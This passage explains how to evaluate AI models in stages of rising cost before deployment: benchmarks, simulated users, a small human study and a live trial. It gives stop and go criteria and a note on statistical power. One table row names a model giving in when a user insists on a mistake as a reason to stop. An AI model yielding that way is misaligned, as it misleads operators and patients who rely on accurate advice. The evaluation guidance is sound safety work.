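These methods work best in order of cost, so that people and patients encounter only models that have passed the cheaper tests.

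| Test | Reason to stop | Reason to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | The model is far behind the alternatives, or makes dangerous errors even with complete information | A good score doesn't show how the model copes with what users leave out |
| Simulated user | The model fails to ask for missing facts, or gives in when a user insists on a mistake | Simulated users may be more cooperative than real ones |
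| Small human study | Operators decide worse with the model, or often accept its serious errors | Test cases lack real consequences and the pressures of daily work |
| Live trial | Harm exceeds a limit set in advance, or the benefit is too small to justify the cost | The organisation can adopt the model and keep monitoring it |

If operators overlook good advice in the small study, developers can keep the model, change the interface and repeat the study without rerunning the benchmark.

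Software that reads a scan directly from the scanner has no conversation to simulate, so it can go straight from a static benchmark to a reader study. An organisation whose simulator has not been validated can still use it to look for failures, but should not reject a model on its average score with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every field to see whether the ranking holds.

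The small human study can detect only large effects. With 200 independent decisions in each group and accuracy around 70%, the margin of error for the difference is about nine percentage points either way. The study can therefore catch a model that badly misleads operators, but it cannot establish a three-point gain. Evaluators can also fine-tune the simulator on some of the study's conversations and check it against others, and they can add the messages that led to errors to the static benchmark for the next model.
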